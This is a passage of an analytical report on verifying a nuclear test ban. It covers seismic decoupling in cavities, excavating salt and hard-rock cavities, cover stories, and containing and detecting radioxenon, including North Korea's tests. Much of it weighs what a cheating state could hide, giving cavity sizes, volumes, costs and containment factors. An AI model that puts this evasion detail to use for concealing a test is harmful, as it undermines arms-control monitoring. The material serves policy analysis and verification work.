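100 / 8 = 12.5 for a yield of 8 kt

100 / 6.4 = 15.6 for a yield of 10 kt

The National Research Council gives the factor as 12 to 15. Proportionality is reasonable to assume here because both explosions were at about the same depth. Even the slope of 0.75 that the council uses for ordinary tests would raise the factor to only 21–25, about a third of Sterling's.

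The cavity did not hide the test. The council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded it well, as did stations as far away as Canada, and that news reports at the time described it as a decoupled nuclear test. But Kitov (2026) claims in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation* that decoupling hid the explosion from observers outside the Soviet Union. The council's account is much better supported, because Kitov gives no recordings as evidence and his claim is hard to reconcile with a magnitude measured at distant stations.

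Azgir gave a lower decoupling factor than Sterling because the explosion had less room relative to its yield. The table shows each cavity's volume divided by the yield fired in it.

| Explosion | Yield | Cavity volume per kiloton | Calculated factor | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 1966 | 0.38 kt | about 51,000 m³ | about 125, before the shot | about 72 |
| Azgir, 1976 | 8 to 10 kt | 21,000 to 27,000 m³ | 50 to 65, long after the shot | 12 to 15 |

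The Azgir cavity had roughly half as much volume per kiloton as Sterling's, and its decoupling factor was about a fifth as large. By Latter's rule of 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton, the cavity was about a third of the required size. In Cowboy, a charge that exceeded the permitted pressure by a factor of 15 had lost only three-quarters of its decoupling. Azgir lost about four-fifths, although it exceeded the permitted pressure by far less. The gradual loss that Latter had found in shallow salt therefore did not hold for a nuclear explosion at depth. The council concludes that the decoupling factor in salt drops steeply as the cavity pressure rises from one to two times the overburden pressure.

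The Soviet Union also fired six small nuclear devices, of 0.01 to 0.5 kt, in another Azgir cavity between 1975 and 1979. These tests don't help settle the question because that cavity was full of water, which carries the shock to the wall and largely prevents decoupling.

### Why the calculations missed Azgir

In calculations published in 1994 and 2009, modellers tried to account for both nuclear explosions. They adjusted their description of the salt until it gave Sterling's factor of 72, then applied it to Azgir. They obtained factors of 50 to 65, about four times too high.

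Errors in the Azgir measurements are unlikely to explain the gap. The factor of 12 to 15 comes from stations 785 to 2,760 km away. Instruments within 110 km gave much less certain values, but these were also well below both calculated values. An error in the yield would have to be very large to explain the gap. If amplitude is proportional to yield, a factor of 50 would require the 1976 device to have released 32 kt instead of 8 to 10.

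The National Research Council thinks the error probably came from how the models described the salt. Modellers took its strength from small laboratory samples or from salt that no explosion had disturbed, but the salt around both cavities had already been through a coupled nuclear explosion. Sterling could not reveal much of the error because it barely overdrove its cavity. Several descriptions of the salt can be adjusted to give a decoupling factor of 72 for Sterling, yet they lead to widely different predictions at twice the energy density. Two of the modellers, Goldstein and Glen, acknowledged in the subtitle of a 1993 paper that prediction is harder than simulation.

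Mathews and McMillan's earlier estimates had the same weakness. For salt that stiffens as it deforms, they expected decoupling to worsen by no more than a factor of 1.8 when the cavity pressure was two and a half times the overburden pressure. Decoupling at Azgir was about five times worse than at Sterling, although the cavity pressure was probably only about one and a half times the overburden, judging from Sterling's pressure and the two cavity volumes.

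The calculations for Sterling and Azgir predicted more muffling than the experiments measured, and the council reports that later calculations for Cowboy did too. Trusting such calculations will lead a monitor to overestimate what a cheater can hide and a cheater to produce a larger signal than planned.

### Hard rock and other shapes

Many countries, including North Korea, lack salt suitable for large cavities and would have to use other rock, where there is very little evidence from nuclear tests. In 1985 the United States fired a small device, Mill Yard, in soft rock at the Nevada test site, in a hemispherical cavity with a radius of 11 metres. Several analysts have tried to estimate how much the cavity muffled the explosion, and the National Research Council treats the answer as uncertain. Two somewhat larger explosions in cavities of the same size may have been slightly decoupled. Mill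 Yard is also weak evidence about a militarily useful test, because fully decoupling 1 kt in the same rock would take a spherical cavity with a radius of about 40 metres and 96 times the volume of Mill Yard's. A test in soft rock also cannot show how granite or limestone would respond.

The best hard-rock evidence comes from chemical explosions. *Seismic characteristics of cavity decoupled explosions in limestone* (Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, 1997) analysed a series that Soviet scientists fired in the summer of 1960 in a mine in Kirghizia, now Kyrgyzstan. Some of the cavities were spheres 3.5 to 10 metres across, and others had different shapes. A one-ton charge in a sphere with a radius of 2.88 metres gave a decoupling factor of about 25 at low frequencies. Simulations that matched the recordings implied a factor of about 60 for a nuclear explosion of the same yield in the same cavity.

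The difference between 25 and 60 makes these results hard to use. A chemical charge fills the cavity with its own hot gases, while a nuclear device mostly heats the air already there, so equal energies can load the wall differently. Converting chemical results to nuclear ones requires a model of the rock, and models had already failed at Azgir. The council finds decoupling factors of 20 to 40 across all the chemical experiments in hard rock, which used charges from a few pounds to about ten tons. It regards the conversion to nuclear explosions as unsettled and suggests that monitors assume a maximum of 40.

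The shape of the cavity matters because a tunnel is much easier to dig than a large sphere. Kitov cites the limestone series for a factor of only 5 to 10 in long, tunnel-like cavities, and says that a sphere muffles best. Recordings made close to the shots suggest that shape matters less than Kitov claims, because they gave the same low-frequency factor even for cavities six or more times as long as they were wide. Simulations gave the same result. Even if the average factor is unaffected, the blast hits the nearest walls of a long cavity harder than it would hit the wall of a sphere with the same volume. A long cavity also has more wall, so it is more likely to have cracks that could let gas escape. A state using a tunnel therefore could not safely assume the factor for a sphere.

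### New experiments in Nevada

The United States has begun to fill some of these gaps with chemical explosives. The work is part of Physics Experiment 1, a series run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Myers, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, describe three underground explosions in P Tunnel at the Nevada site, each with the same 13,580 kg charge:

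- PE1-A, in a small chamber backfilled with sand, so that the explosion was coupled.
- PE1-B, planned for 2026 in a hemisphere with a radius of 11 metres, meant to give full decoupling.
- PE1-DL, planned for 2027 in a hemisphere with a radius of 3.8 metres, meant to give partial decoupling.

Because the charges are identical, researchers can compare the signals directly. At Azgir, they had to estimate the signal from a coupled explosion of the same yield, and the estimate depended on how they scaled it. The larger chamber also has the same dimensions as the Mill Yard cavity, which should help researchers compare chemical and nuclear explosions. PE1-DL will be the most relevant to the dispute over the calculations, because the calculations failed worst for partial decoupling.

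PE1-A, which the team fired on 18 October 2023, was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). Seismometers recorded it at least 300 km away. The charge also contained tracers, including radioactive xenon, so that the team could follow gas through the rock. Samplers detected tracer gases in the tunnel over the following hours and days. Arena reports in *Explosive evidence* (2025) that researchers at Los Alamos were using the data to check their models and had begun to revise their ideas about how electromagnetic waves and carbon monoxide travel through the site's rock. These findings come from a coupled explosion, so they don't yet test decoupling.

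On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off another chemical explosion in P Tunnel. The agency said the experiment focused especially on detecting decoupled explosions (NNSA 2026). Accelerometers and seismometers measured ground motion, and infrasound sensors recorded low-frequency sound in the air. Other instruments measured electromagnetic signals, gases, radioactive tracers and the weather. The agency plans to use the data to check its models and refine its detection algorithms. It did not publish the size of the charge or call the shot PE1-B, but the place, year and purpose match the 2024 plan for PE1-B.

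The announcement linked the experiment to the American allegation that China conducted a decoupled test in June 2020. China calls the allegation "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*). By early December 2026, no decoupling factor from the September shot had been published. The project's data policy lets the team keep each phase's data private for two years, so outside seismologists may have to wait until autumn 2028. The results will apply most directly to explosions of about 16 tons in Nevada's layered tuff, and they will not show what happens with explosions of several kilotons in salt or granite.

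### What so few measurements allow anyone to predict

A cheater's main difficulty is the steep drop in decoupling between Sterling and Azgir. Specialists generally agree that a cavity about 73 metres across, at a depth of 900 metres in salt, would fully decouple 5 kt, and the Azgir cavity is almost exactly that size. On the National Research Council's figures, a fully decoupled 5 kt explosion there would have a magnitude of about 3.1, below the IMS's 2007 detection threshold of 3.4 for the region. But if the device yielded 8 to 10 kt instead, the magnitude would be 4.06, as it was in 1976, and the signal would be about nine times stronger for at most twice the yield.

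A state testing a new design may not know its yield in advance to within a factor of two, since the test is often meant to measure it. The state could leave a margin by digging a larger cavity, which takes more excavation, or by testing a smaller device, which gives less useful data. It could also fire chemical charges in its own rock first, as the Americans are doing, but it would still have to estimate from the results how a nuclear explosion would behave.

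Monitors also extrapolate in the usual estimate that a cavity could make 10 kt look like 150 tons. They apply a factor of 70, measured at 0.38 kt, to a yield 26 times larger, and nobody has fully decoupled an explosion of that size. It is still prudent for them to plan for a factor of 70 in salt, because no nuclear explosion has demonstrated a larger one.

For hard rock, the council advises monitors to assume a decoupling factor of up to 40, but thinks a cautious cheater should count on only 10 to 20 and test no more than 500 tons. To catch a 500-ton test, a monitor would therefore want to be able to detect a coupled explosion of about 12 tons, while the tester would have to plan for a signal as large as that from a coupled explosion of 25 to 50 tons.

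## Finding or digging a large enough cavity

To muffle a test of a kiloton or more, a state needs an air-filled cavity as large as an industrial gas store, hundreds of metres underground. Creating one takes months or years and brings up an enormous amount of salt or rock, so a monitor may be able to find the site before the test. Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, a report for the US Geological Survey, concluded that neither geology nor engineering would do much to stop a determined state. Sykes (2000), a Columbia University seismologist who helped to negotiate the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, had argued in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* that both would greatly hinder all but small tests.

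### How much salt has to come out

For 1 kt in salt, Leith assumes a sphere with a radius of 25 metres at a depth of 828 metres. Its volume is

V = (4/3) π × 25³ ≈ 65,500 m³

Rock salt weighs about 2.16 tonnes per cubic metre, so this is about 141,000 tonnes of salt. Hauling it away in 20-tonne trucks would take about 7,000 trips, or nearly 20 a day for a year.

Solution mining avoids the trucks because operators drill a well, pump in water to dissolve the salt and pump out the brine. As a rule of thumb, each cubic metre of cavity takes seven cubic metres of fresh water. At Huntorf in Germany, engineers dissolved two caverns of 150,000 cubic metres each in 14 months, an average of about 360 cubic metres of salt a day per cavern. The table applies these figures to larger tests.

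| Yield | Diameter of sphere | Volume | Salt | Truckloads, if mined dry | Water, if dissolved | Time to dissolve at Huntorf's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 50 m | 65,500 m³ | 141,000 t | 7,000 | 460,000 m³ | 6 months |
| 5 kt (National Research Council) | 73 m | 204,000 m³ | 440,000 t | 22,000 | 1.4 million m³ | 19 months |
| 5 kt (Leith) | 86 m | 333,000 m³ | 720,000 t | 36,000 | 2.3 million m³ | 2.5 years |
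| 10 kt | 108 m | 660,000 m³ | 1.4 million t | 71,000 | 4.6 million m³ | 5 years |

The two estimates for 5 kt differ mainly because the smaller sphere would put more pressure on the cavity wall. Relative to the weight of the rock above, that pressure would be about 15 per cent higher than in the Sterling test. Decoupling drops steeply at pressures not far above Sterling's, so a cautious cheater would prefer the larger sphere.

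### Reusing the cavity from an earlier explosion

A coupled explosion in salt leaves a cavity that may stay open for years, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed at Sterling and Azgir. According to the National Research Council, the first explosion has to be 14 to 20 times larger than the test that its cavity can fully decouple. To prepare a cavity for a 1 kt test, a state would therefore first have to set off 14 to 20 kt, far above the IMS's detection threshold. No state could hide that, so a cheater could only use explosion cavities that already exist.

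Few cavities are large enough. The council counts eight Soviet cavities that could fully decouple explosions of 1 kt or more, up to 4.2 kt. All eight are at Azgir in Kazakhstan or Bukhara in Uzbekistan, so Russia lost them when the Soviet Union broke up. The cavities inside Russia could fully decouple at most 0.5 to 0.9 kt. Near Astrakhan, the Soviet Union set off 15 explosions of about 3 to 15 kt in the 1980s to make storage space for gas condensate, but most or all of those cavities closed within several years. Monitors know the location of every explosion of 2 kt or more in salt. Earthquakes are very rare in these places, so even a small seismic event there would attract attention.

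### Dissolving a new cavity

The oil and gas industry has built thousands of caverns in salt. A typical one in the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve is 61 metres wide and 610 metres tall, with far more volume than a 10 kt test would need. Leith estimates that dissolving the salt to make a cavity for a 1 kt test would cost $118,000, or $1.80 per cubic metre, excluding land, wells and pipelines. At the reserve's Big Hill site, the whole project cost $21.80 per cubic metre, which would put a 1 kt cavity at about $1.4 million. Both sums are small compared with the cost of a nuclear weapons programme.

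A finished cavern is full of brine, however, which would transmit an explosion's energy well to the surrounding rock. The state would have to pump the cavern dry, and specialists disagree about how safe that is. The National Research Council warns that such caverns may collapse, and estimates that an air-filled one can be stable down to at most 880 to 1,280 metres, depending on the temperature and purity of the salt. Leith cites an older estimate of nearly 2,000 metres and gives examples of caverns that survived. Huntorf's two caverns were each at atmospheric pressure for the five months it took to remove the brine, and a compressed-air cavern at McIntosh in Alabama spent more than six months at that pressure without a rockfall. But at Kiel in Germany, a cavern's roof fell in while operators were pumping out the brine.

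Leith and Sykes even draw opposite lessons from the same cavern, a lens-shaped one at Bryan Mound in Texas with a roof 366 metres across. Leith considers it remarkably stable because it lost only about 4 per cent of its volume in the 30 years after its operators abandoned it empty. Sykes points out that the operators abandoned it because it had lost pressure, probably through cracks in the rock above the salt. A leaking cavity would be of little use to a cheater, even if it didn't collapse. Nobody is known to have fired a nuclear device in a solution-mined cavity, so neither side has direct evidence.

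Operators must also dispose of the brine. Sykes notes that even minute amounts of salt are detectable in a river or lake. Releasing the 141,000 tonnes of salt from a 1 kt cavity evenly over a year into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would add about 45 milligrams of salt per litre, which an ordinary water test would detect. But monitors cannot count on finding the brine in a river or lake. Operators at coastal sites can discharge it into the sea, and the National Research Council acknowledges that operators in some places could draw water from one aquifer and inject the brine into another.

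### Which countries have suitable salt

Salt deposits are widespread, but many are too thin or too deep for a large cavity, or lack the water needed to make one. Leith's survey covers the nuclear-armed states and several others that worried American officials at the time. The table combines its ratings for nine of these countries with obstacles that Leith, Sykes and the National Research Council describe.

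| Country | Salt suitable for solution mining | Obstacles for a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Widespread | Covers only a few per cent of the country; many beds too thin; none at Novaya Zemlya |
| China | Widespread | Little water in the north-west; none at Lop Nur |
| Iran | Widespread | Little water in many areas |
| Iraq | Widespread | Mostly confined to a belt of foothills between Iran and Syria |
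| Pakistan | Limited | Little water; none at its two test sites |
| India | Very limited | None at its test site, Pokharan |
| Israel | Very limited | Confined to the Dead Sea region |
| Libya | Very limited | Little water; thickness and depth unknown |
| North Korea | None known | Would have to use other rock |

Salt rated "widespread" can also be of poor quality. *Mathematical model of salt cavern leaching for gas storage* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2018) reports that most Chinese salt lies in thin beds, and that more than 20 per cent of the material does not dissolve. In one cavern at Jintan, in eastern China, the residue raised the floor by about 56 metres and took up about 35 per cent of the volume. Caverns of this kind usually take three to seven years to build, much longer than Huntorf's. A Chinese cavity for a test of several kilotons could therefore take longer to build than the first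 table suggests, giving monitors more time to notice it.

### Excavating hard rock

Every country has hard rock such as granite, but miners have to blast it and carry it out. For a 1 kt test in granite, Leith assumes a spherical cavity with a radius of 20 metres. Digging it would mean removing 33,500 cubic metres of rock, which weighs about 90,000 tonnes and fills 4,500 trucks. The National Research Council cites later work by the seismologist John Murphy, who concluded that a cavity in hard rock must have nearly the same radius as one in salt. That would double the volume and require nearly 9,000 truckloads.

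The span of the roof limits the size of the cavity. Because spheres are hard to excavate, Leith assumes that a state would dig a long room with the same volume. A room eight times as long as it is wide and high must be 16 metres wide for 1 kt, 27 for 5 kt and 35 for 10 kt. Engineers have built many rooms up to about 35 metres wide. The widest engineered hall in Leith's survey, an Olympic ice rink at Gjøvik in Norway, spans 61 metres, but it lies only 25 to 50 metres below the surface, far too shallow to contain a substantial nuclear explosion. Below 1,000 metres, where the pressure of the overlying rock can approach the rock's strength, the widest rooms in one survey were only 18 metres wide.

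Deep excavation is also slow. The cavern for the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, 22 metres across and ten storeys tall, took 30 months to build at a depth of more than 2 kilometres, even with the advantage of an existing nickel mine.

Leith compares existing caverns with the volumes required at a depth of 828 metres, but most of the caverns are much shallower, and the required volume is inversely proportional to depth. The Vihanti mine in Finland, for example, has a chamber of about 350,000 cubic metres, slightly more than Leith's requirement for 10 kt. But the chamber is only about 200 metres down, where 1 kt would need about 139,000 cubic metres. It could therefore fully decouple about 2.5 kt, or 1.3 kt if Murphy's radius is right. Sykes made the same objection to an earlier list of ten of the world's largest rock caverns, which Leith had helped to compile. Five were far too shallow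 and two had no recorded depth. Sykes calculated that the other three could fully decouple only about 1.5 kt.

Leith estimates that digging a cavity in hard rock would cost about $2.2 million for a 1 kt test and about $25 million for a 10 kt test, in 1994 prices and excluding access tunnels and concealment. But Leith writes that secretly building a 10 kt cavity in hard rock deep enough to contain the explosion would be "a landmark achievement", and rates a cavity for 20 kt as not feasible.

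### How far the specialists disagree

The argument over cavities reached the US Senate in October 1999, shortly before it rejected the CTBT. Majority leader Trent Lott quoted Larry Turnbull, chief scientist of the intelligence community's arms control staff, who had called decoupling "credible for many countries". Turnbull argued from the mining and petroleum literature that large cavities were feasible in both salt and hard rock, and would cost much less than making the nuclear material for a device. He also thought a state could contain the radioactive debris.

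Sykes replied that besides digging the hole, the state must secretly dispose of what it removes and keep the cavity stable. Turnbull's industrial examples show that companies can build large caverns, but those companies had no need to hide them. Turnbull also listed two Soviet nuclear explosions in mines as evasive tests. The National Research Council reports that 47 stations recorded the first, a 2.1 kt explosion on the Kola peninsula in 1972, and that a Norwegian array detected the second, a 0.3 kt explosion in Ukraine in 1979.

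Leith and Sykes disagree less than the Senate debate suggested. Leith thinks that any country could dig a cavity for a test of 1 kt or less, and Sykes accepts that tests below a kiloton might be possible in hard rock. Above 10 kt, Leith agrees that monitors would probably detect even a fully decoupled explosion in most of Eurasia. They disagree about tests from 1 to 10 kt. Leith thinks cavities for these tests are feasible in both salt and hard rock. Sykes thinks they are feasible only in salt, and only for a country with Russia's testing experience, and he expects monitors to catch tests of a few kilotons there.

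The industrial record supports Leith on salt, where companies routinely build caverns of the necessary size and depth. It favours Sykes on hard rock, because the largest hard-rock caverns are shallow. The National Research Council largely sides with Sykes, but its analysis draws heavily on Sykes's publications, so its support is not fully independent.

### Cover stories and what they leave visible

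A state would probably disguise the excavation as an ordinary industrial project. Drilling rigs, pipes and ponds are common around salt domes because oil and gas often collect there. The National Academy of Sciences considers satellite imagery a major source of evidence on underground tests, and the tanks and ponds of a large oil store are easy to see from above. But a gas store can be much harder to spot. Leith shows one in Texas where the wellhead may be the only visible trace of the mining, and Perkins, writing in *Science News*, notes that a solution mine needs only a few pumps and pipes at the surface. Leith worries most about existing gas and air stores, which operators can empty quickly without any visible sign.

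Satellite radar can also measure how far the ground has sunk between two passes. *Mining-Induced Time-Series Deformation Investigation Based on SBAS-InSAR Technique* applied the method to a 5.7-square-kilometre field in Hunan, China, where companies had been dissolving salt since 2002. A single deep cavity would be much harder to spot. If a 1 kt cavity lost 3 per cent of its volume in a year, and the ground sank by the same total volume across a circle 2 km wide, the average drop would be about 0.6 mm. That is close to the smallest drop satellite radar can measure, so the method is more likely to reveal a large or badly built cavity.

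Gas storage would not explain a seismic signal. Salt miners do not use large explosive charges, and most salt regions have few earthquakes. But Leith suggests that a state could blame a small signal on natural earthquakes or oil exploration where salt, oil fields and earthquakes occur together, as in parts of Iran and Iraq.

In hard rock, an existing mine gives an innocent reason for the blasting, trucks and heaps of waste rock, and Leith thinks it would greatly improve the chances of hiding the work. A monitor could still look for more waste rock than the mine's output explains. Many developing countries would also have to import specialised drilling machines and expertise, so Leith suggests watching international sales of both.

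Leith also recommends that monitors map thick salt deposits and keep a database of solution mines and the companies that run them. States could voluntarily declare their large caverns and deep mines, which would make an undeclared one more suspicious.

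## Keeping radioactive gases underground

A cavity muffles the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion but does not reduce its radioactivity, so a muffled, or "decoupled", 5 kt test creates as much radioactive xenon as any other 5 kt test. The National Academy of Sciences therefore warns that a decoupled test of 1 to 5 kt could release significant debris even if its seismic signal is weak. A state that dug its cavity unnoticed would still have to keep the gas underground.

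Gas can also prove that an explosion was nuclear. After North Korea's 2009 test, seismic waves alone could not show this, but a clear xenon measurement would have. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* reports that Geoffrey Forden, a scientist at MIT, thought the country could have faked the test by filling an underground room with 2,500 tons of TNT, using about four ten-ton truckloads a day for two months. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, considered a bluff technically possible but highly implausible, because thousands of tons of explosive would have had to go off at once and the preparations would have been noticed.

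### From the explosion to the detector

Fission splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, including several radioactive isotopes of xenon. Some of the xenon forms directly, and more forms as radioactive iodine decays, so the amount underground peaks a few days after the explosion. Xenon is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with the rock and is difficult to trap.

Radioactive gas can escape in three ways. In a vent, it bursts out through cracks or a failed seal within seconds or hours. In a seep, it rises slowly through fractures over weeks or months, as changes in air pressure at the surface draw it out. Workers can also release it when they drill into the cavity for samples or ventilate a tunnel. At Mill Yard, a small American test in 1985, ventilating the tunnel released 5.9 curies of radioactive material.

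The wind then carries the gas away and dilutes it. A monitoring station draws in a large volume of air, separates the xenon, compresses it and measures its radiation. Each isotope emits gamma rays with characteristic energies. Xenon-133 also emits a beta particle and a gamma ray together, so a detector can exclude most other radiation by counting only such pairs. Meteorologists run a computer model of the winds backwards to find the region the gas could have come from, and a seismic signal can narrow this to a particular site. The United States also flies aircraft into the predicted path of the gas to collect samples.

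The isotopes decay at very different rates. The table shows how much of each remains after three weeks and after 55 days, the delay before the CTBTO's stations detected gas from North Korea's 2013 test. The figures exclude xenon produced by decaying iodine.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 3 weeks | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | none | none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.19 days | 0.1% | none |
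| Xenon-133 | 5.24 days | 6% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 29% | 4% |
| Argon-37 | 35.04 days | 66% | 34% |

According to the Congressional Research Service, xenon-133 can be detected at long range for up to about three weeks. The National Research Council cites a CTBTO calculation for a 1 kt underground test that promptly leaks 10 per cent of its xenon. A network of 39 stations with gas detectors would have an average 88 per cent chance of detecting it within 14 days, and putting gas detectors at all 80 radionuclide stations would raise this to about 97 per cent. A careful cheater would leak much less than 10 per cent, so the chance of detection would be lower.

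### Telling a test from a reactor

Nuclear power stations and plants that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon. Xenon-133 alone is therefore weak evidence of a test, so analysts compare the proportions of several xenon isotopes. An explosion creates its fission products in an instant, while a reactor runs for months, during which the short-lived isotopes decay almost as fast as they form and the longer-lived ones build up. As a result, fresh xenon from an explosion contains more xenon-135 relative to xenon-133, and more xenon-133m relative to xenon-131m, than reactor xenon does. When analysts plot one ratio against the other, explosions and power reactors generally fall in different areas of the graph.

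Medical-isotope plants are harder to rule out. They irradiate uranium for only a few days and process it soon afterwards, so their xenon can resemble xenon from a test. The National Research Council reports that civilian sources such as these put a few samples a year in the IMS's highest category of suspicion.

The ratios also show when fission took place. Once the iodine has decayed, the ratio R of xenon-133 to xenon-131m after a further t days is

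R(t) = R(0) × 2^(−t/9.4)

The 9.4 days follows from the two half-lives, since 1/5.24 − 1/11.84 = 1/9.4. But if a station detects only xenon-133, analysts have no ratio and must rely on wind models and records of civilian plants' releases. Biegalski, in *Panel Discussion on the International Monitoring System of the Comprehensive Test-Ban Treaty*, reports that specialists disagreed in 2009 about how predictable the civilian background was. Some thought each station needed its own criteria because average levels varied by several orders of magnitude, while others found the background fairly consistent. They agreed that they needed daily emissions data from the plants.

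Argon-37 avoids much of this difficulty because almost no civilian source emits it. It forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium, which is present in nearly all rock and soil. The IMS does not measure it, but inspectors could look for it at a suspected site, and its long half-life would give them more time. They could inspect only if the treaty were in force or the host country gave permission. Roland Purtschert, a physicist at the University of Bern, was confident that automatic stations could also detect argon-37 from a distance. Monitors would first need to develop the equipment and measure the natural background more thoroughly.

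### How often past tests leaked

Many past underground tests released some radioactivity.

| Tests | Number | Record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–1992 | 723 | 105 containment failures, 287 operational releases, 322 contained, 9 other | National Research Council |
| Soviet Union, Semipalatinsk | 345 | Half fully contained; most of the rest seeped, and under 4% vented | Leith |
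| Soviet Union, Novaya Zemlya | 42 | 28 leaked gas, including three significant vents | Leith |
| France, Pacific atolls | 140 with a nuclear yield | 121 showed no sign of leakage | Leith |

These figures depend on what each country counted as a leak. American officials classed a test as contained if normal equipment detected nothing off-site and no unexpected release occurred on-site within 24 hours, so a seep a week later did not count as a leak. The National Academy of Sciences cites Russian papers stating that every underground test at Novaya Zemlya released radioactivity.

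The National Research Council judges that at least half of tests near 1 kt or larger might release enough xenon for the IMS to detect off-site, even with experienced testers. This is a rough guide to what a cheater could achieve. Soviet testers tolerated slow seeps and mainly wanted to keep the gas inside Soviet territory for five days, so a state determined to prevent any leak might do better. But modern detectors would find leaks that older equipment missed.

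France buried its tests deeper relative to their yield than the other two countries did, and Leith argues that a cheater could improve containment the same way. However, wet carbonate rock and seawater above the French tests held back any gas, so depth may not fully explain their success. Going deeper would also make it harder to excavate a wide cavity in hard rock.

### What monitors found after North Korea's tests

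North Korea's six announced tests show how much gas evidence can vary, even at a single site.

| Test | Gas evidence | Delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Xenon in South Korea, then at Yellowknife, Canada | 2 to 5 days; 12 days | Near the border; thousands of km |
| May 2009 | None reported | – | – |
| February 2013 | Xenon-133 and xenon-131m at Takasaki, Japan; less at Ussuriysk, Russia | 55 days at Takasaki | About 1,000 km to Takasaki |
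| January and September 2016 | Raised xenon levels, with no public finding that they came from the tests | – | Neighbouring stations |
| September 2017 | Xenon-133 in and off South Korea; possible late leak at Ussuriysk | Within 10 days; about a month or more | Regional |

In 2006, a Swedish team took a mobile sampler to South Korea. *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea* (Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues, 2009) concluded that the xenon strongly indicated a nuclear test. At Yellowknife, xenon-133 peaked at 0.74 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or about one decay every 22 minutes in each cubic metre of air. That was well above the equipment's detection limit of about 0.3. The three nearest particle stations detected nothing, which the CTBTO considers normal for a well-contained underground explosion.

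In 2009, the network had more stations in the region that could detect radioactive gases, but they found no xenon from the test. CTBTO staff calculated that, if the explosion was nuclear, more than 99.9 per cent of the xenon must have stayed underground. They assumed a 4 kt explosion and an immediate leak. A later leak might have gone unnoticed, because most of the xenon would have decayed before it escaped.

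The 2013 test did leak late. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency found nothing significant in the first three weeks, according to JAEA's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. Then two xenon isotopes appeared at Takasaki. The CTBTO (2013) reported that their ratio pointed to fission more than 50 days earlier, which fitted the date of the test. *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* estimates that the gas escaped about seven weeks after the explosion, in more than one release. Each release contained about 7 × 10¹¹ becquerels of xenon-131m, or about 1 to 10 per cent of the xenon from a 10 kt explosion. Some doubt about the source remained, since wind modelling also pointed to a second possible region in East Asia, partly because of civilian emissions.

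Natural seepage or work at the site could have let the gas out. The 5.9 curies from Mill Yard equal about 2.2 × 10¹¹ becquerels, nearly a third of the xenon-131m in one of the North Korean releases. The comparison is rough because Mill Yard's figure covers other radioactive material, but it suggests that opening a tunnel could expose a test that the rock had contained. A cheater might therefore have to leave the site sealed for months and give up collecting samples from the cavity.

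The 2017 test was North Korea's largest, but the gas evidence was weak. South Korea found xenon-133 nine times on land and four times at sea and attributed it to the test (Japan Times, 2017). It had not found the other isotopes it needed to identify the type of bomb (Daily Sabah, 2017). Ross, Gaebler and Ceranna, of Germany's geological survey, later concluded that most of the September detections probably came from background sources. They thought some xenon at Ussuriysk in October might have leaked from the test cavity. For the two 2016 tests, Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues (2017) examined whether raised xenon levels could have come from a late leak, but left the final judgement to the treaty's member states.

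### Whether a muffled test is easier to contain

Leith thinks a state could contain a decoupled test with considerable confidence, especially in salt. After Sterling, the American decoupled explosion of 1966, instruments up to several kilometres away recorded no radiation above background. Some gas seeped along the firing cable, but workers cut and sealed the cable. The larger coupled explosions that had created the Sterling and Azgir cavities also leaked little or nothing. When drillers reached those cavities months later, the pressure inside was below atmospheric, so the gas was not pushing outwards. Salt also helps contain gas because it slowly flows and closes cracks.

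Decoupling may remove one cause of leaks. A coupled explosion vaporises rock, and the resulting gas can push xenon out through fractures. An explosion in a large cavity vaporises far less rock. Vitaly Adushkin, whose institute advised on containment for many Soviet tests, told Leith that it was feasible to fully contain a decoupled test in hard rock. He based this on Soviet tests in small underground rooms, which had only partly decoupled the explosions.

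The National Research Council considers leaks far more likely from a decoupled test in hard rock. The shock from a coupled explosion melts the surrounding rock, which helps to contain the gas, but a decoupled explosion leaves the wall solid, with its existing cracks. For a 1 kt decoupled test a kilometre deep in salt, the National Academy of Sciences calculates that gas at around 150 atmospheres would press on about 8,000 square metres of wall. A similar cavity in hard rock would expose many cracks to that pressure. Cracks in hard rock do not heal as they do in salt, and some of the main techniques for containing coupled tests would not work for decoupled ones.

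The evidence favours Leith on salt, although Sterling yielded only 0.38 kt. Nobody is known to have fully decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock, so the question remains open there. Leith also assumed that the IMS might miss a seep of less than 10 per cent of the gas from a 1 kt test. North Korea's tests suggest that this threshold is too high. The CTBTO calculated that stations in the region would have detected a prompt leak of 0.1 per cent from 4 kt in 2009, equivalent to 0.4 per cent from 1 kt. In 2013 they detected a leak seven weeks after the explosion. A cheater could still leak more gas undetected at a site that was far from any station or not upwind of one.

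The new chemical explosions in Nevada may help resolve the dispute, because the team is also tracking how tracer gases escape. If the team publishes comparable results from coupled and decoupled explosions, researchers can see how a cavity affects leakage, at least in Nevada's tuff.

### Tests too small to detect from a distance

Some experiments release so little energy that testers can contain them in a steel vessel underground. Seismometers and distant air samplers are of little use for detecting them. The United States interprets the CTBT as banning any nuclear test with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small its yield. The number of neutrons N in such an experiment changes according to

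dN/dt = αN

The American interpretation forbids supercritical tests, in which α rises above zero and the reaction grows, but permits subcritical tests, in which α stays below zero and the reaction dies away.

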